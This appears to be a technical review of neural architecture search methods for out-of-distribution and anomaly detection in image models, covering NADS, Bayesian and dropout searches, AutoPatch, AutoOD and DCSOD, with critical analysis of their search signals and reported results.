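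However, the detector relies on how much the architectures disagree about unfamiliar images, and the signal neither measures this nor encourages variety. The mean over any mixture of architectures can't exceed the value for the best one, and the variance can't fall below zero, so the score is highest when all the probability is on the architecture with the highest likelihood. An ordinary search for likelihood gives the same result, and Ardywibowo and colleagues wanted to avoid such a search because of the failures described above. Any variety in their ensemble must come from near-ties between architectures or from stopping the search before it reaches this optimum.

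The search space keeps Glow's overall layout of four blocks with 32 flow steps each. Every step contains a rescaling layer, a reversible 1 × 1 convolution that mixes the channels, and a coupling layer. Only the network inside the coupling layer is open to the search, which chooses each of its operations from this list:

- average pooling or max pooling over 3 × 3 areas, which replaces each value with the average or the largest value around it;
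- separable convolutions of size 3 × 3 or 5 × 5, which filter each feature map separately before combining them;
- dilated convolutions of size 3 × 3 or 5 × 5, whose weights are spaced apart to cover a larger area;
- a skip connection, an identity operation that passes the input on unchanged, or a zero operation that removes the link.

Choosing one operation from a list is a discrete decision, so gradient descent can't adjust it directly. NADS gets around this with the Gumbel-softmax relaxation. Each operation i has a probability φᵢ, which the search learns. At each step, the method draws a random number u between 0 and 1 for each operation, computes the noise gᵢ = −log(−log u), and gives the operation the weight

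bᵢ = exp((log φᵢ + gᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp((log φⱼ + gⱼ)/τ).

The layer's output is the weighted sum of the operations' outputs. For example, if three operations have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and noise values of 0.1, 1.0 and −0.5, a temperature τ of 0.1 gives weights of 97%, 3% and 0%, so the layer uses almost only the first operation. A τ of 1.5 gives weights of 51%, 40% and 9%. Gradients can pass through these weights to the probabilities, so the search can train the probabilities and the shared network weights together.

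A low temperature better approximates choosing a single operation, and Ardywibowo and colleagues describe lowering it gradually. In their experiments, however, they set it to 1.5. At that setting, the search mostly evaluates blends of operations, while the final networks have one operation in each place, so the ranking of architectures may differ between the search and the final networks.

The search runs for 10,000 steps and takes less than one day on a single consumer graphics card. Each step uses four sampled architectures to estimate WAIC and a batch of four images. The whole search therefore processes 40,000 images, less than one full pass through the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, so its likelihood estimates come from networks at a very early stage of training. Building the detector takes additional compute, because Ardywibowo and colleagues draw five architectures from the final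 distribution and retrain each one for 150,000 steps. They then compute WAIC over the five, giving more weight to the architectures that had a higher probability in the search.

### What the search selected

Ardywibowo and colleagues ran the search on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, house numbers, handwritten digits and photographs of faces. The most probable architectures had much in common. The early layers were simple chains with a few convolutions or average pooling. The deeper layers were more complicated and had skip connections, some arranged as in a ResNet. The search almost never selected max pooling.

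Ardywibowo and colleagues suggest that max pooling is unsuitable for detection because it discards information, but this doesn't fit well with how a flow works. A coupling layer is reversible whatever its small network computes, so pooling inside that network can't remove information from the image. It can only make the predictions of scale and shift worse. Max pooling is more likely absent because it lowers the likelihood of the training images. Given Kirichenko and colleagues' findings, predicting neighbouring pixels better isn't clearly an advantage for detection.

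Ardywibowo and colleagues suggest that skip connections carry a stronger training signal to the early layers and make training faster and more stable. This may well be true, but it doesn't explain why they would help detection. NADS is also a gradient-based search, and the usual bias of such searches towards skip connections may have contributed to their selection. The published experiments don't test whether these choices matter, which could be done by removing the skip connections from the selected architectures, or adding max pooling, and measuring the change in AUROC.

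### How well the ensemble detects

Ardywibowo and colleagues compared the five-model ensemble with MSP, ODIN and outlier exposure on 21 pairs of familiar and unfamiliar data. Their accuracy-guided DARTS baseline also did worse than NADS in most of these tests. The table gives FPR95 for some of the pairs:

| Familiar data | Unfamiliar data | MSP | ODIN | Outlier exposure | NADS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
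| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 23.2 | 21.6 | 3.1 | 0.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 30.5 | 36.5 | 8.4 | 17.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN (scenes) | 14.6 | 3.9 | 15.2 | 0.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 33.1 | 45.4 | 26.6 | 36.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 62.5 | 78.2 | 60.0 | 45.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 46.2 | 32.8 | 42.9 | 45.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN (scenes) | 69.4 | 17.6 | 57.5 | 38.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | Places365 (scenes) | 63.2 | 63.3 | 57.8 | 0.0 |

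NADS had a lower FPR95 than outlier exposure on 17 of the 21 pairs, even though only outlier exposure trains on extra unfamiliar images. Many of the differences are small, since both methods made almost no errors on the easier pairs. The median improvement was about one percentage point.

The hardest test with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data used CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar data. NADS wrongly accepted 36.4% of the unfamiliar images, compared with 26.6% for outlier exposure and 33.1% for plain MSP, although its AUROC was higher than MSP's, at 91.2% against 88.7%. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, ODIN was clearly better than NADS on two of the unfamiliar datasets, house numbers and LSUN.

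The abstract's "up to 57% improvement in accuracy" comes from a single pair, CIFAR-100 against the scene photographs in Places365, where FPR95 fell from 57.8% with outlier exposure to 0.01%. That difference of about 57 percentage points is a drop in wrongly accepted images at one threshold, rather than a gain in accuracy. The abstract also gives the number of test configurations as 15, but the results include 21.

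Even this large difference may have little to do with the search. In the corresponding test with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, an ensemble of ordinary Glow models wrongly accepted only 1.0% of the Places365 images, so changing from a classifier to a group of flows was evidently enough to detect almost all of them. Ardywibowo and colleagues also resized every image to 64 × 64 pixels. This enlarges CIFAR images but shrinks most scene photographs, and traces of the resizing may have made the two datasets easier to tell apart.

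The comparison is also uneven in computation, because it sets five flows against single classifiers. On CIFAR-10 and house numbers, Ren and colleagues found that averaging five classifiers raised AUROC from 91.0% to 93.7%. Comparing NADS with an ensemble of five classifiers would have been fairer.

### Is the gain due to the search or to variety?

The best evidence for the search itself is a comparison with an ensemble that uses Glow's standard architecture throughout. Ardywibowo and colleagues trained this architecture several times from different random starting weights. The test used only CIFAR-10 as the familiar data:

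| Unfamiliar data | FPR95, one fixed architecture (%) | FPR95, NADS (%) | AUROC, one fixed architecture (%) | AUROC, NADS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 50.1 | 17.1 | 93.5 | 97.7 |
| Textures | 6.2 | 0.3 | 97.7 | 99.8 |
| Places365 (scenes) | 1.0 | 0.0 | 99.6 | 100 |
| LSUN (scenes) | 34.4 | 0.4 | 91.6 | 99.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 65.1 | 36.4 | 78.4 | 91.2 |

The gains on CIFAR-100, LSUN and house numbers are large. Both ensembles consist of flows and are trained without unfamiliar data, so neither property can explain the difference. The gain of almost 13 points in AUROC on CIFAR-100 is also larger than expected from ordinary variation between training runs, although the results include no repeated searches to confirm this.

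But the two ensembles differ in several ways. The models in the NADS ensemble have different architectures, and WAIC depends on how much models disagree. Different architectures are likely to disagree more about strange images than copies of one architecture do, whether or not they were chosen carefully. The search space may also contain many networks better than Glow's standard one, in which case even a random choice would improve the results. The weights given to the five models could also contribute.

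Testing an ensemble of five architectures drawn at random from the same space would separate these effects. If it matched NADS, the gain would come from the variety of architectures or the search space. If it performed like the fixed ensemble, the gain would come from the search. Ardywibowo and colleagues don't report this comparison, although it would have required no new method. They show that adding more models pushes the WAIC of unfamiliar images further below that of familiar ones, which suggests that disagreement between the models is important.

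Research on classifiers makes variety a plausible cause. In *Neural Ensemble Search for Uncertainty Estimation and Dataset Shift*, Zaidi, Zela and colleagues (2020) compared ensembles of different architectures with ensembles that repeat one architecture. The varied ensembles were more accurate, better calibrated and more robust to changes in the data. They could outperform the others even when their individual networks were weaker on average, so the benefit didn't depend on finding the best architectures. However, these results concern the classifiers' predictions under changed conditions, not the detection of unfamiliar classes.

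### Later tests of WAIC

Other researchers have had mixed results with WAIC, even on the pair of datasets that made it look promising. In their paper on typicality, Nalisnick and colleagues trained five Glow models on CIFAR-10 but could not reproduce the perfect separation from house numbers, whose WAIC scores overlapped with those of CIFAR-10 or were higher. Neither the optimiser nor the early stopping used in the original experiment made a difference.

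Ren and colleagues tested WAIC with five models of another type, PixelCNN++, which predicts each pixel from the previous ones. AUROC on the same pair was only 14.6%, compared with 9.5% for a single model. On clothing against digits it was 22.1%, and on DNA sequences from unknown bacteria WAIC was practically no better than likelihood. But Ardywibowo and colleagues' ensemble of ordinary Glow models reached 93.5% on CIFAR-10 and house numbers, so the success of Choi and colleagues was not entirely due to chance. WAIC apparently depends heavily on details of the models or their training that nobody has identified.

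Two of these disappointing results appeared in 2019, before NADS. Ardywibowo and colleagues describe WAIC as robust, and they cite the typicality paper for its explanation of the likelihood problem but not for its failure to reproduce the WAIC result. Later favourable comparisons are not always independent evidence. *On the Out-of-distribution Generalization of Probabilistic Image Modelling* (2021) lists a perfect AUROC for WAIC on colour images, but it repeats the original figure instead of measuring it again. On greyscale images, WAIC's AUROC in the same comparison is much lower than that of the paper's own method.

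There are also theoretical doubts about WAIC. In *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Morningstar, Ham and colleagues (2020) object that it doesn't address how likelihood behaves in high dimensions and may therefore be unreliable elsewhere. Alexander Alemi, one of the three researchers who proposed WAIC as a detector, is a co-author. A later analysis, *Resultant* (2024), concludes that WAIC reliably improves on a single model's likelihood only when the ensemble is very large, but about five models is the practical limit. NADS uses four models for the search and five for detection.

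Newer flows still give some unfamiliar inputs a high likelihood. Cao, Lu and Svendsen (2026), in *Local Diagnostics of Continuous Normalizing Flow for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found this problem in flows for speech synthesis, which transform their input continuously instead of in separate layers. They detected mispronounced speech sounds better with measures of the path an input takes through the flow. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) addresses the same problem for images.

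A future search could keep the flows and replace WAIC with a better score. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) proposes correcting the likelihood for the image's simplicity, estimated with an ordinary image compressor. Only WAIC beat this score among the generative-model methods compared in the paper, and only in two cases. The score needs just one model and no unfamiliar images. It would still have to guide the search, though, and a high score on familiar images doesn't guarantee a low score on others.

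Ren and colleagues came closer to solving that last problem. They trained a second model on images with some pixel values replaced at random, and subtracted its log-likelihood from the first model's. The background contributes about equally to both and largely cancels out. On CIFAR-10 against house numbers, this raised AUROC from 9.5% to 93%. They usually chose the settings using another unfamiliar dataset, but for clothing against digits they also tried using lightly corrupted training images. This gave an AUROC of 95.8%, compared with 99.6% with real unfamiliar images.

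## Can artificial or scarce anomalies guide the search?

A search that uses only familiar images, as NADS does, can't measure how a candidate network responds to unfamiliar ones. Researchers who lack suitable unfamiliar images can make artificial ones or rely on a handful of real ones. Ren and colleagues used lightly corrupted training images to tune their detector, with some success. Choosing an architecture this way is riskier, because the search favours candidates that respond well to the substitutes, whether or not they respond well to real unfamiliar images.

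### Searching for networks with random weights

In *Model Architecture Adaption for Bayesian Neural Networks*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2022) search for networks in which some layers have random weights. Such a Bayesian layer stores a mean and variance for each weight and uses them to draw a new value every time it runs. To classify an image, the network runs ten times and combines the results. If the ten results differ a lot, the prediction is uncertain.

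Running the whole network ten times per image is slow, so Wang and colleagues allow random weights only at the end of the network, and the search determines how many of the last layers are Bayesian. If a five-layer network has two Bayesian layers, the first three layers run once per image and only the last two run ten times.

The search also chooses the number of channels and the activation function of each layer, the filter size of each convolutional layer, and the variances of the random weights. For the handwritten digits of MNIST, the overall layout comes from LeNet5, a small network with two convolutional layers, and for CIFAR-10 it comes from ResNet18. Since the search can't add or remove connections, its results provide no evidence about how layers should be connected.

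A small controller network assigns a probability to each option, and the search trains the combination with the highest probabilities. Early in the search, Wang and colleagues add noise to these probabilities, because the controller otherwise sometimes settled on a poor combination too soon. The search solves a two-level problem like the one in DARTS:

minimise L_val(θ*(a), a) over a, where θ*(a) is the θ that minimises L_train(θ, a).

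Here θ stands for the network's weights and a for the controller's parameters. The inner level trains the weights to classify the training images. The outer level adjusts the controller to lower a different loss on validation data. Finding the best weights for every a would take far too long, so the search alternates between training the weights for a few steps and updating the controller.

The validation loss contains the search signal for detection:

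L_val = L_likelihood + α · Var(familiar) − γ · Var(artificial).

The first term is the usual classification loss. The other two estimate how much the predictions vary between random draws of the weights, on familiar and on artificial unfamiliar images. Wang and colleagues set α and γ to 0.01 to keep the three terms at a similar size. Suppose two candidates both have a classification loss of 0.30. Candidate A has variances of 2 on familiar and 3 on artificial images, so its total is 0.30 + 0.02 − 0.03 = 0.29. Candidate B has variances of 4 and 12, so its total is 0.30 + 0.04 − 0.12 = 0.22. B ranks higher because its total is lower, even though its predictions vary more on familiar images.

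The artificial images affect only the validation loss, which is used to choose the architecture. Outlier exposure instead uses extra images to train the classifier's weights.

### Making unfamiliar images from familiar ones

Wang and colleagues make the artificial images with a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks trained on the familiar images. The encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers, its latent code, and the decoder turns a code back into an image. For each number in the code, the encoder gives a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the number is drawn at random from a normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation. Wang and colleagues produce unfamiliar images by increasing the standard deviation to σ + β.

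If μ is 0.5 and σ is 0.1, about 95% of the draws lie between 0.3 and 0.7 when β is 0, and between −1.7 and 2.7 when β is 1. The decoder returns roughly the original image when β is 0, and larger values produce stranger images. Wang and colleagues argue that this method allows more varied changes than adding noise to the pixels or rotating the image.

It is less certain that the results are unfamiliar. Training a standard variational autoencoder pulls the codes of all the images towards a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Noise with β at 1 is therefore about as wide as the whole region of familiar codes, and may turn a 3 into something like an 8 rather than a non-digit. NAS-OoD also uses generated images, but it keeps them in their original classes because it aims at generalisation.

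Wang and colleagues repeated the search with different validation data to test whether the artificial images helped. They measured the certainty gap, the average certainty on familiar images minus the average on unfamiliar ones. The unfamiliar images came from FashionMNIST, a dataset of clothing pictures.

| Generated images in the search | Accuracy on MNIST (%) | Certainty gap, MNIST and FashionMNIST |
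|---|---|---|
| None | 99.23 | 0.0421 |
| β = 0 | 99.08 | 0.0036 |
| β = 1 | 99.10 | 0.2026 |

This comparison isolates the effect of the search signal better than any in the NADS paper, because the search space and method stay the same. When β is 0, both variance terms concern ordinary-looking digits and carry equal weight, so they nearly cancel and leave only the classification loss. Neither of the first two searches used images that differ much from the training data, yet their gaps differ by about 0.04. Random variation between searches could explain that difference, but probably not the increase to 0.20.

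However, Wang and colleagues chose β = 1 after comparing several values on this same pair of datasets. FashionMNIST therefore influenced the setting that produced the best result on it, even though, as they point out, the search itself never used any of the unfamiliar test datasets. They kept the same β for CIFAR-10, which makes those results a fairer test.

### How good are the searched networks?

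With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and house numbers (SVHN) as the unfamiliar data, the searched network had by far the largest certainty gap:

| Method | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 (%) | Certainty gap, CIFAR-10 and SVHN | Run time per batch (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 91.8 | 0.0453 | 11 |
| All layers Bayesian | 91.9 | 0.0484 | 188 |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 91.8 | 0.0444 | 104 |
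| Searched network | 91.4 | 0.1883 | 35 |

The searched network's gap was about four times the ensemble's, and it took about a third of the time, although it was three times slower than an ordinary network. The ensemble did better on MNIST, where its gap was 0.2792 with FashionMNIST as the unfamiliar data, compared with 0.2026 for the searched network. Wang and colleagues suggest that CIFAR-10 may need an ensemble of more than ten networks because it is the harder task.

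The ensemble's CIFAR-10 result also looks suspicious because its average certainty on house numbers was 0.948, almost the same as a single network's 0.947. Averaging usually lowers certainty wherever networks disagree. If one network gives "cat" 90% and "dog" 10%, and another gives the reverse, the averaged probabilities are 50% each. The ten networks may have agreed almost perfectly, or the calculation may have averaged each network's highest probability instead of averaging the probabilities first and then taking the highest. That mistake would make the ensemble look worse than it is.

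The certainty gap is also a poor substitute for AUROC. Suppose a network gives every familiar image a certainty of 0.99, but gives 30% of the unfamiliar images a certainty of 0.30 and the other 70% a certainty of 0.999. The gap is then 0.20, about the same as in the best search on MNIST, but the AUROC is only 30%, worse than guessing. If another network gives all familiar images 0.99 and all unfamiliar ones 0.98, its gap is only 0.01 but its AUROC is perfect. The searched network may well be a better detector than the ordinary one, but the published image results aren't enough to confirm this.

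Wang and colleagues also tested corrupted versions of the familiar images, with "level 1" as the mildest setting. These images keep their classes, so a good network should still recognise many of them. But on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, every method classified only 10% to 11% of the level 1 images correctly, which is chance level for ten classes. Zaidi and colleagues used a different set of corruptions on CIFAR-10, and their ensembles still classified over 70% of images correctly at the third of five levels. Evidently, either Wang and colleagues' level 1 was not mild or an error in preparing the images or labels affected the test.

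The only other test with a mild change rotated MNIST digits by 30 degrees. The searched network and the ensemble both classified about 85% of these digits correctly. The ensemble's average certainty also fell to 85%, but the searched network's stayed at 95%, so the searched network was overconfident.

### Do artificial anomalies rank detectors correctly?

A search can use artificial anomalies if the candidates rank in the same order on them as on real anomalies. Fung, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Model Selection of Anomaly Detectors in the Absence of Labeled Validation Data*, tested this on ten pretrained networks, five ResNets and five vision transformers. For each network, an image's anomaly score was how far its features lay from those of the three most similar normal images. The 329 tasks included treating one bird species as normal and the others as anomalies, and finding defects in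 industrial products.

Fung and colleagues made the artificial anomalies from 10 or 20 normal images per task. One method copies a piece of an image to another place in the same image. The other uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to blend two normal images. In seven of eight cases, the network with the highest AUROC on the artificial anomalies was also the best on real anomalies.

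They also found that images from Tiny ImageNet, a common choice for outlier exposure, were of little use for choosing a network because they were so different from the normal images that they were easy to detect. When every candidate has an AUROC close to 100%, the remaining differences are a poor guide to which is best. The artificial anomalies therefore need to be fairly similar to the normal images. The blended images, which have realistic textures and backgrounds but odd contents, worked best for birds and flowers.

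These results are encouraging for architecture search, but the ten networks ranged from a small ResNet to a very large transformer. Candidates in one search space are usually much more alike, so they are harder to rank. Artificial anomalies can also mislead when real ones look quite different. *A Domain Knowledge Informed Approach for Anomaly Detection* (2025), a study of unusual sounds in electric cars, also mentions this limitation.

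### Random noise as the anomaly

The simplest artificial anomaly is random noise. *Hardware-Aware Neural Dropout Search for Reliable Uncertainty Prediction on FPGA* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2024) uses it to choose dropout layers for networks that run on FPGAs, chips with reconfigurable circuits. A dropout layer switches off some of a network's units. If it stays active after training, repeated runs give different answers, much as they do with random weights. The search keeps the convolutional layout fixed and chooses among four kinds of dropout at each of several positions. ResNet18 has four positions, which gives 4⁴ = 256 combinations.

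Zhang and colleagues train one supernet that contains all the combinations, then use evolution to maximise

η · accuracy − μ · ECE + β · aPE − λ · latency.

The Greek letters are weights that the user sets, and this β is unrelated to Wang and colleagues' noise strength. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how much confidence differs from accuracy on familiar images. Average predictive entropy (aPE) measures how evenly the network spreads its probabilities over the classes when the input is Gaussian noise. With ten classes, entropy ranges from 0, when all the probability is on one class, to about 2.3, when every class gets 10%.

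This signal has a serious weakness as a guide to detection, because it rewards high entropy on noise without comparing it with entropy on familiar images. A network that gave every class equal probability on every image would get the highest possible score. The accuracy and calibration terms can counteract this, but only if the user gives them enough weight.

Different networks also scored best on the two measures of uncertainty. ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 had its highest entropy on noise, 0.99, with the most common kind of dropout at all four positions. That network's calibration error was 7.4%, the worst of the four uniform designs. The best calibrated network had an error of 3.6% but an entropy of only 0.63. It also used a single kind of dropout throughout, so mixing kinds, the main idea behind the search, improved neither measure in this case.

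Liang and colleagues' comparison showed that a network that is better than another at detecting noise may be worse at detecting photographs. Zhang and colleagues didn't test their networks on real unfamiliar images.

### One real example of each defect

Factories usually have many pictures of good products and few of defective ones. *Neural Architecture Search for Visual Anomaly Segmentation* (Kerssies and Vanschoren, 2023) presents AutoPatch, a method for this situation. AutoPatch marks the defective pixels in a photograph rather than deciding whether the whole image is unfamiliar.

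The method needs no training because it takes candidates from a supernet that other researchers had trained on ImageNet. It runs photographs of normal products through a candidate and stores the features of small patches. In a new photograph, patches whose features are far from all the stored features are probably defective. The search chooses the network's dimensions, such as its width and filter sizes, along with the layers that supply the features and the size of the patches. It tries 2,000 candidates, looking for the best balance between accuracy and computation, and takes less than eight hours on average on one graphics card.

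Kerssies and Vanschoren tested AutoPatch on 15 product and material categories from the MVTec dataset. The search used one defective image for each type of defect, or about five images per category. Their measure, region-weighted average precision, weights small and large defects equally.

| Method | Region-weighted average precision (%) |
|---|---|
| PatchCore, a similar method with a hand-designed network | 60.1 |
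| AutoPatch, one example per defect type | 69.1 |
| AutoPatch, two examples | 72.7 |
| AutoPatch, four examples | 73.3 |
| AutoPatch, search on the test set itself | 76.6 |

The last row shows what the search could achieve with complete information, as an upper reference point. With one example of each defect type, the search achieved on average more than half of the possible gain over PatchCore, but results varied widely between repeated searches. Toothbrushes have only one type of defect, so the search relied on a single defective image, and precision averaged 37.5%, plus or minus 17 points.

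AutoPatch with one example did not improve AUROC, reaching 98.26% compared with 98.38% for PatchCore. Only 2.7% of the test pixels are defective, so a detector can have a very high AUROC and still flag more good pixels than defective ones. The search had also optimised precision instead of AUROC.

Most of the improvement probably came from choosing better layers and patch sizes for the comparison with normal images, rather than from the network's own dimensions. Replacing PatchCore's large network with one that needs about a sixtieth of the computation left its average precision at 60.1%. When Kerssies and Vanschoren fixed the width, filter size and expansion ratio at their largest values and searched only the remaining choices, AutoPatch reached 70.4%, slightly more than with the full search. Searching the network's dimensions mainly reduced computation.

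AutoPatch shows that a search can work with few anomalies, but every type of defect in its test set also appeared in the search.

### Searching for the definition of an outlier

Li, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *AutoOD*, search over the detection method as well as the architecture. Their detectors are convolutional autoencoders, which compress an image and then reconstruct it. An autoencoder trained only on normal images should reconstruct unusual ones less accurately. The search chooses the details of each layer, the way of measuring reconstruction error, and one of four definitions of an outlier:

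- an image that the autoencoder reconstructs badly;
- an image in a region of the feature space with few normal images;
- an image that belongs to none of the clusters of normal images;
- an image far from the centre of the normal images.

With six layers, the space contains about 4 × 10²³ combinations. Reinforcement learning trains a controller to propose candidates that detect outliers well on a validation set. The controller gets a bonus for exploring less familiar parts of the space, and the search reuses good earlier candidates. In one test, the bonus raised AUROC from 96.5% to 98.5%, while reusing candidates added only about 0.1 points.

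Li and colleagues compared AutoOD with random search over the same space, which the NADS paper did not do for its method. AutoOD's five best candidates were consistently better on average, which suggests that the search method itself helped.

However, AutoOD needs real outliers, which make up 5% of the validation set and appear to come from the same dataset as the test outliers. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and Tiny ImageNet as the unfamiliar data, AutoOD reached an AUROC of 84.0%, compared with 72.6% for MSP and 81.6% for ODIN. On the LSUN scene photographs, it reached 80.0%, below ODIN's 85.6%.

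The baselines in this comparison seem weak. MSP reached only 75.2% on the scene photographs, but in the NADS paper a hand-designed network with MSP reached 95.4% on the same pair of datasets. Different versions of the scene photographs may explain part of the difference. Even so, AutoOD did not clearly improve on a good ordinary classifier, although unlike a classifier it doesn't need class labels.

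The architectures AutoOD selected add little to the evidence on network design. Its search space has no option for skip or dense connections. The search chose between average and max pooling, but the published list includes both "mean" and "average" pooling, which are the same operation. It is unclear, then, whether AutoOD avoided max pooling, as NADS did.

### Choosing with one kind of change and testing with another

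Zaidi and colleagues more carefully separated the changes they used for selection from those in the final test. Their method, Neural Ensemble Search, first trains a pool of networks with different architectures, found by random search or evolution. It then builds an ensemble by repeatedly adding the network that most reduces the ensemble's loss on validation images. For CIFAR-10, the pool contained 400 networks and took 267 GPU-hours to train.

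To prepare for changed conditions, Zaidi and colleagues selected the ensemble using validation images with four kinds of corruption: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and altered colour saturation. They tested it on 15 other kinds, such as snow, fog and pixelation, though some of these resemble the ones used for selection. Gaussian noise, for instance, is similar to speckle noise.

Their experiments on a space of 15,625 small architectures help to separate the effect of the validation images from that of variety. All three ensembles below contain three networks:

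| Ensemble | Error on CIFAR-10, moderate corruption (%) | Error, severe corruption (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One architecture, the best in the space on ordinary validation images | 27.1 | 46.3 |
| One architecture, the best of a random sample on corrupted validation images | 28.3 | 37.1 |
| Different architectures, selected on corrupted validation images | 22.0 | 32.5 |

Under severe corruption, choosing the architecture on corrupted images reduced the error by about nine percentage points, and using different architectures reduced it by almost five more. Under moderate corruption, only using different architectures helped. Artificial corruption can therefore be useful for choosing an architecture even when the test images are corrupted differently, but the benefit depends on how severe the corruption is.

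Like the earlier results from Neural Ensemble Search, these figures measure classification, not detection.

### What researchers must know about anomalies in advance

The five searches need different amounts of information about the inputs they are supposed to handle:

| Search | Substitute for unfamiliar inputs | Knowledge needed in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Images decoded from noisy latent codes | How strong the noise should be |
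| Dropout search | Gaussian noise | Only the mean and spread of the training data |
| Neural Ensemble Search | Four kinds of image corruption | Roughly how conditions may change |
| AutoPatch | One real image per defect type | Every defect type, with the defective pixels marked |
| AutoOD | Real outliers in the validation set | Which validation images are outliers |

Dropout search needs the least information, but its anomalies are the least realistic. AutoPatch and AutoOD use real anomalies, so their search signals are closer to the final task, but someone has to collect and label suitable examples first. Wang and colleagues' method falls in between, since its generated images need no labels but they used real unfamiliar images to choose the noise strength. Fung and colleagues' approach could replace those real images with a second, independent kind of artificial anomaly.

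Zaidi and colleagues chose an architecture using some kinds of change and tested it with others. The test that would matter most for OOD detection would do the same with real images from unknown classes and measure AUROC, but none of the five searches has had it.

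## How does a search score candidates on real unfamiliar images?

DCSOD (Dense Connectivity Search of Outlier Detector) scores its candidates on real images from unknown classes. Fu and colleagues train a candidate to classify CIFAR-10, test it on a mix of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images, and use its AUROC to guide the search. They also run the reverse task, with CIFAR-100 as the familiar data. This method avoids guessing what a realistic artificial anomaly looks like, but the search uses the same pair of datasets as the final test.

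The candidates are ordinary classifiers, so their AUROC depends on the familiarity score and on how they are trained. Fu and colleagues use MSP and the Mahalanobis score for networks trained only on familiar images. They also study networks trained with outlier exposure, using extra images from 80 Million Tiny Images that do not appear in CIFAR. The method dates back to Fu's 2023 doctoral dissertation, *On Impact of Network Architecture for Deep Learning*, so some of the research useful for judging its design is more recent.

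### A search over links

Every candidate network has three stages, and each stage is a stack of three identical cells. Cells can differ between stages, so the search designs three cells for a network that contains nine. A cell is a directed graph, a set of nodes with one-way links between them. Its input node holds the output of the previous cell. Every other node applies one of five convolutions: an ordinary 1 × 1, 3 × 3 or 5 × 5 convolution, or a 3 × 3 or 5 × 5 depthwise convolution, which filters each feature map separately. Node i computes

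Xᵢ = opᵢ(concat{Xⱼ : j < i and there is a link from j to i}),

where opᵢ is the node's convolution and concat joins feature maps as in a DenseNet. The cell's output joins the results of all nodes that have no outgoing link.

A cell with an input (node 0) and three convolution nodes (1, 2 and 3) has six possible links: 0→1, 0→2, 0→3, 1→2, 1→3 and 2→3. If the cell contains only 0→1, 0→2 and 1→3, nodes 1 and 2 both filter the input, and node 3 filters the result of node 1. Nodes 2 and 3 have no outgoing links, so the cell joins their results and passes them on. With only 0→1, 1→2 and 2→3, the cell is a plain chain. With all six links, it is fully dense, and node 3 receives the input and the results of nodes 1 and 2.

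The search space contains only approximate versions of ResNet and DenseNet, although Fu and colleagues list both among its designs. A DenseNet's dense block spans a whole stage and passes on the feature maps of all its layers, while a fully dense DCSOD cell spans a third of a stage and passes on only the last node's maps. A ResNet adds a block's input to its result, but DCSOD has no operation that leaves feature maps unchanged. A convolution after the joining step could learn to imitate the addition, but the design doesn't guarantee that it will.

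Fu and colleagues put the size of the space at 2^(3K(K−1)/2) architectures. The formula fits if K counts a cell's input and its convolution nodes, because the search designs three cells and each of the K(K−1)/2 pairs in a cell either has a link or doesn't. They don't report K, but they say it exceeds the number of available operations, so it is at least 6. With K = 6, there are 15 possible links per cell and 45 in total, which gives 2⁴⁵, or about 3.5 × 10¹³, architectures.

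The search space grows very quickly with K. *CSCO* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) searches a nearly identical space for accurate classifiers. Three of DCSOD's four authors, Tunhou Zhang, Hai Li and Yiran Chen, also worked on that study. The cells in *CSCO* have 16 convolution nodes, and DCSOD's formula would give more than 10¹²² architectures at that size.

The formula also overstates the number of different working networks. A convolution node has nothing to filter without an incoming link. If every convolution node must have at least one, only 1 × 3 × 7 × 15 × 31 = 9,765 of the 32,768 link patterns remain for K = 6, and the total falls to about 9 × 10¹¹. In larger cells, where several nodes have the same operation, two patterns can also describe the same network with its nodes numbered differently. In *NATS-Bench* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2020), a similar effect reduces 15,625 descriptions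 to about 6,500 different networks.

### From 2,000 networks to one

Even the reduced number of candidates is far too large to train them all, so Fu and colleagues use a neural predictor. They train 2,000 randomly chosen architectures for 20 epochs (passes through the training data) each, using half of the CIFAR training images. Each architecture and its AUROC form one example for the predictor. They train the predictor on 1,700 examples and test it on the other 300.

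The predictor is a multilayer perceptron, a simple network without convolutions. Its training loss combines the squared error of the predicted AUROC with a ranking loss, which penalises putting two candidates in the wrong order. The ranking loss matters because small prediction errors can reverse the order of two candidates. If their AUROCs are 88% and 89%, predictions of 88.6% and 88.4% are both close but would rank the worse candidate first.

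An evolutionary search then looks for the architecture with the highest predicted AUROC. Some mutations add or remove a single link, which allows gradual improvement. Others replace the whole graph of one stage with a new random one, which can move the search to a very different part of the space. Fu and colleagues retrain the selected architecture for 300 epochs on the full training set and evaluate it on the test images.

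The procedure follows *Neural Predictor for Neural Architecture Search* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2019) except in the last step. Wen and colleagues train a group of finalists, the architectures with the best predictions, and keep the one that does best on validation images. They tested how to divide a fixed budget between finalists and training examples for the predictor. On a benchmark of about 423,000 architectures, 172 examples worked well, but with 860 the better predictor could not make up for having fewer finalists. DCSOD is at the extreme of this trade-off, with 2,000 examples and a single finalist.

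This is risky because a search for the highest prediction tends to find architectures whose performance the predictor overestimates. Training more finalists would have taken fairly little compute. Ten finalists at 300 epochs each would need 3,000 full passes through the data, compared with the equivalent of 20,000 for one round of training the 2,000 candidates. In CSCO, Zhang, Li and colleagues do evaluate the top five networks before choosing one.

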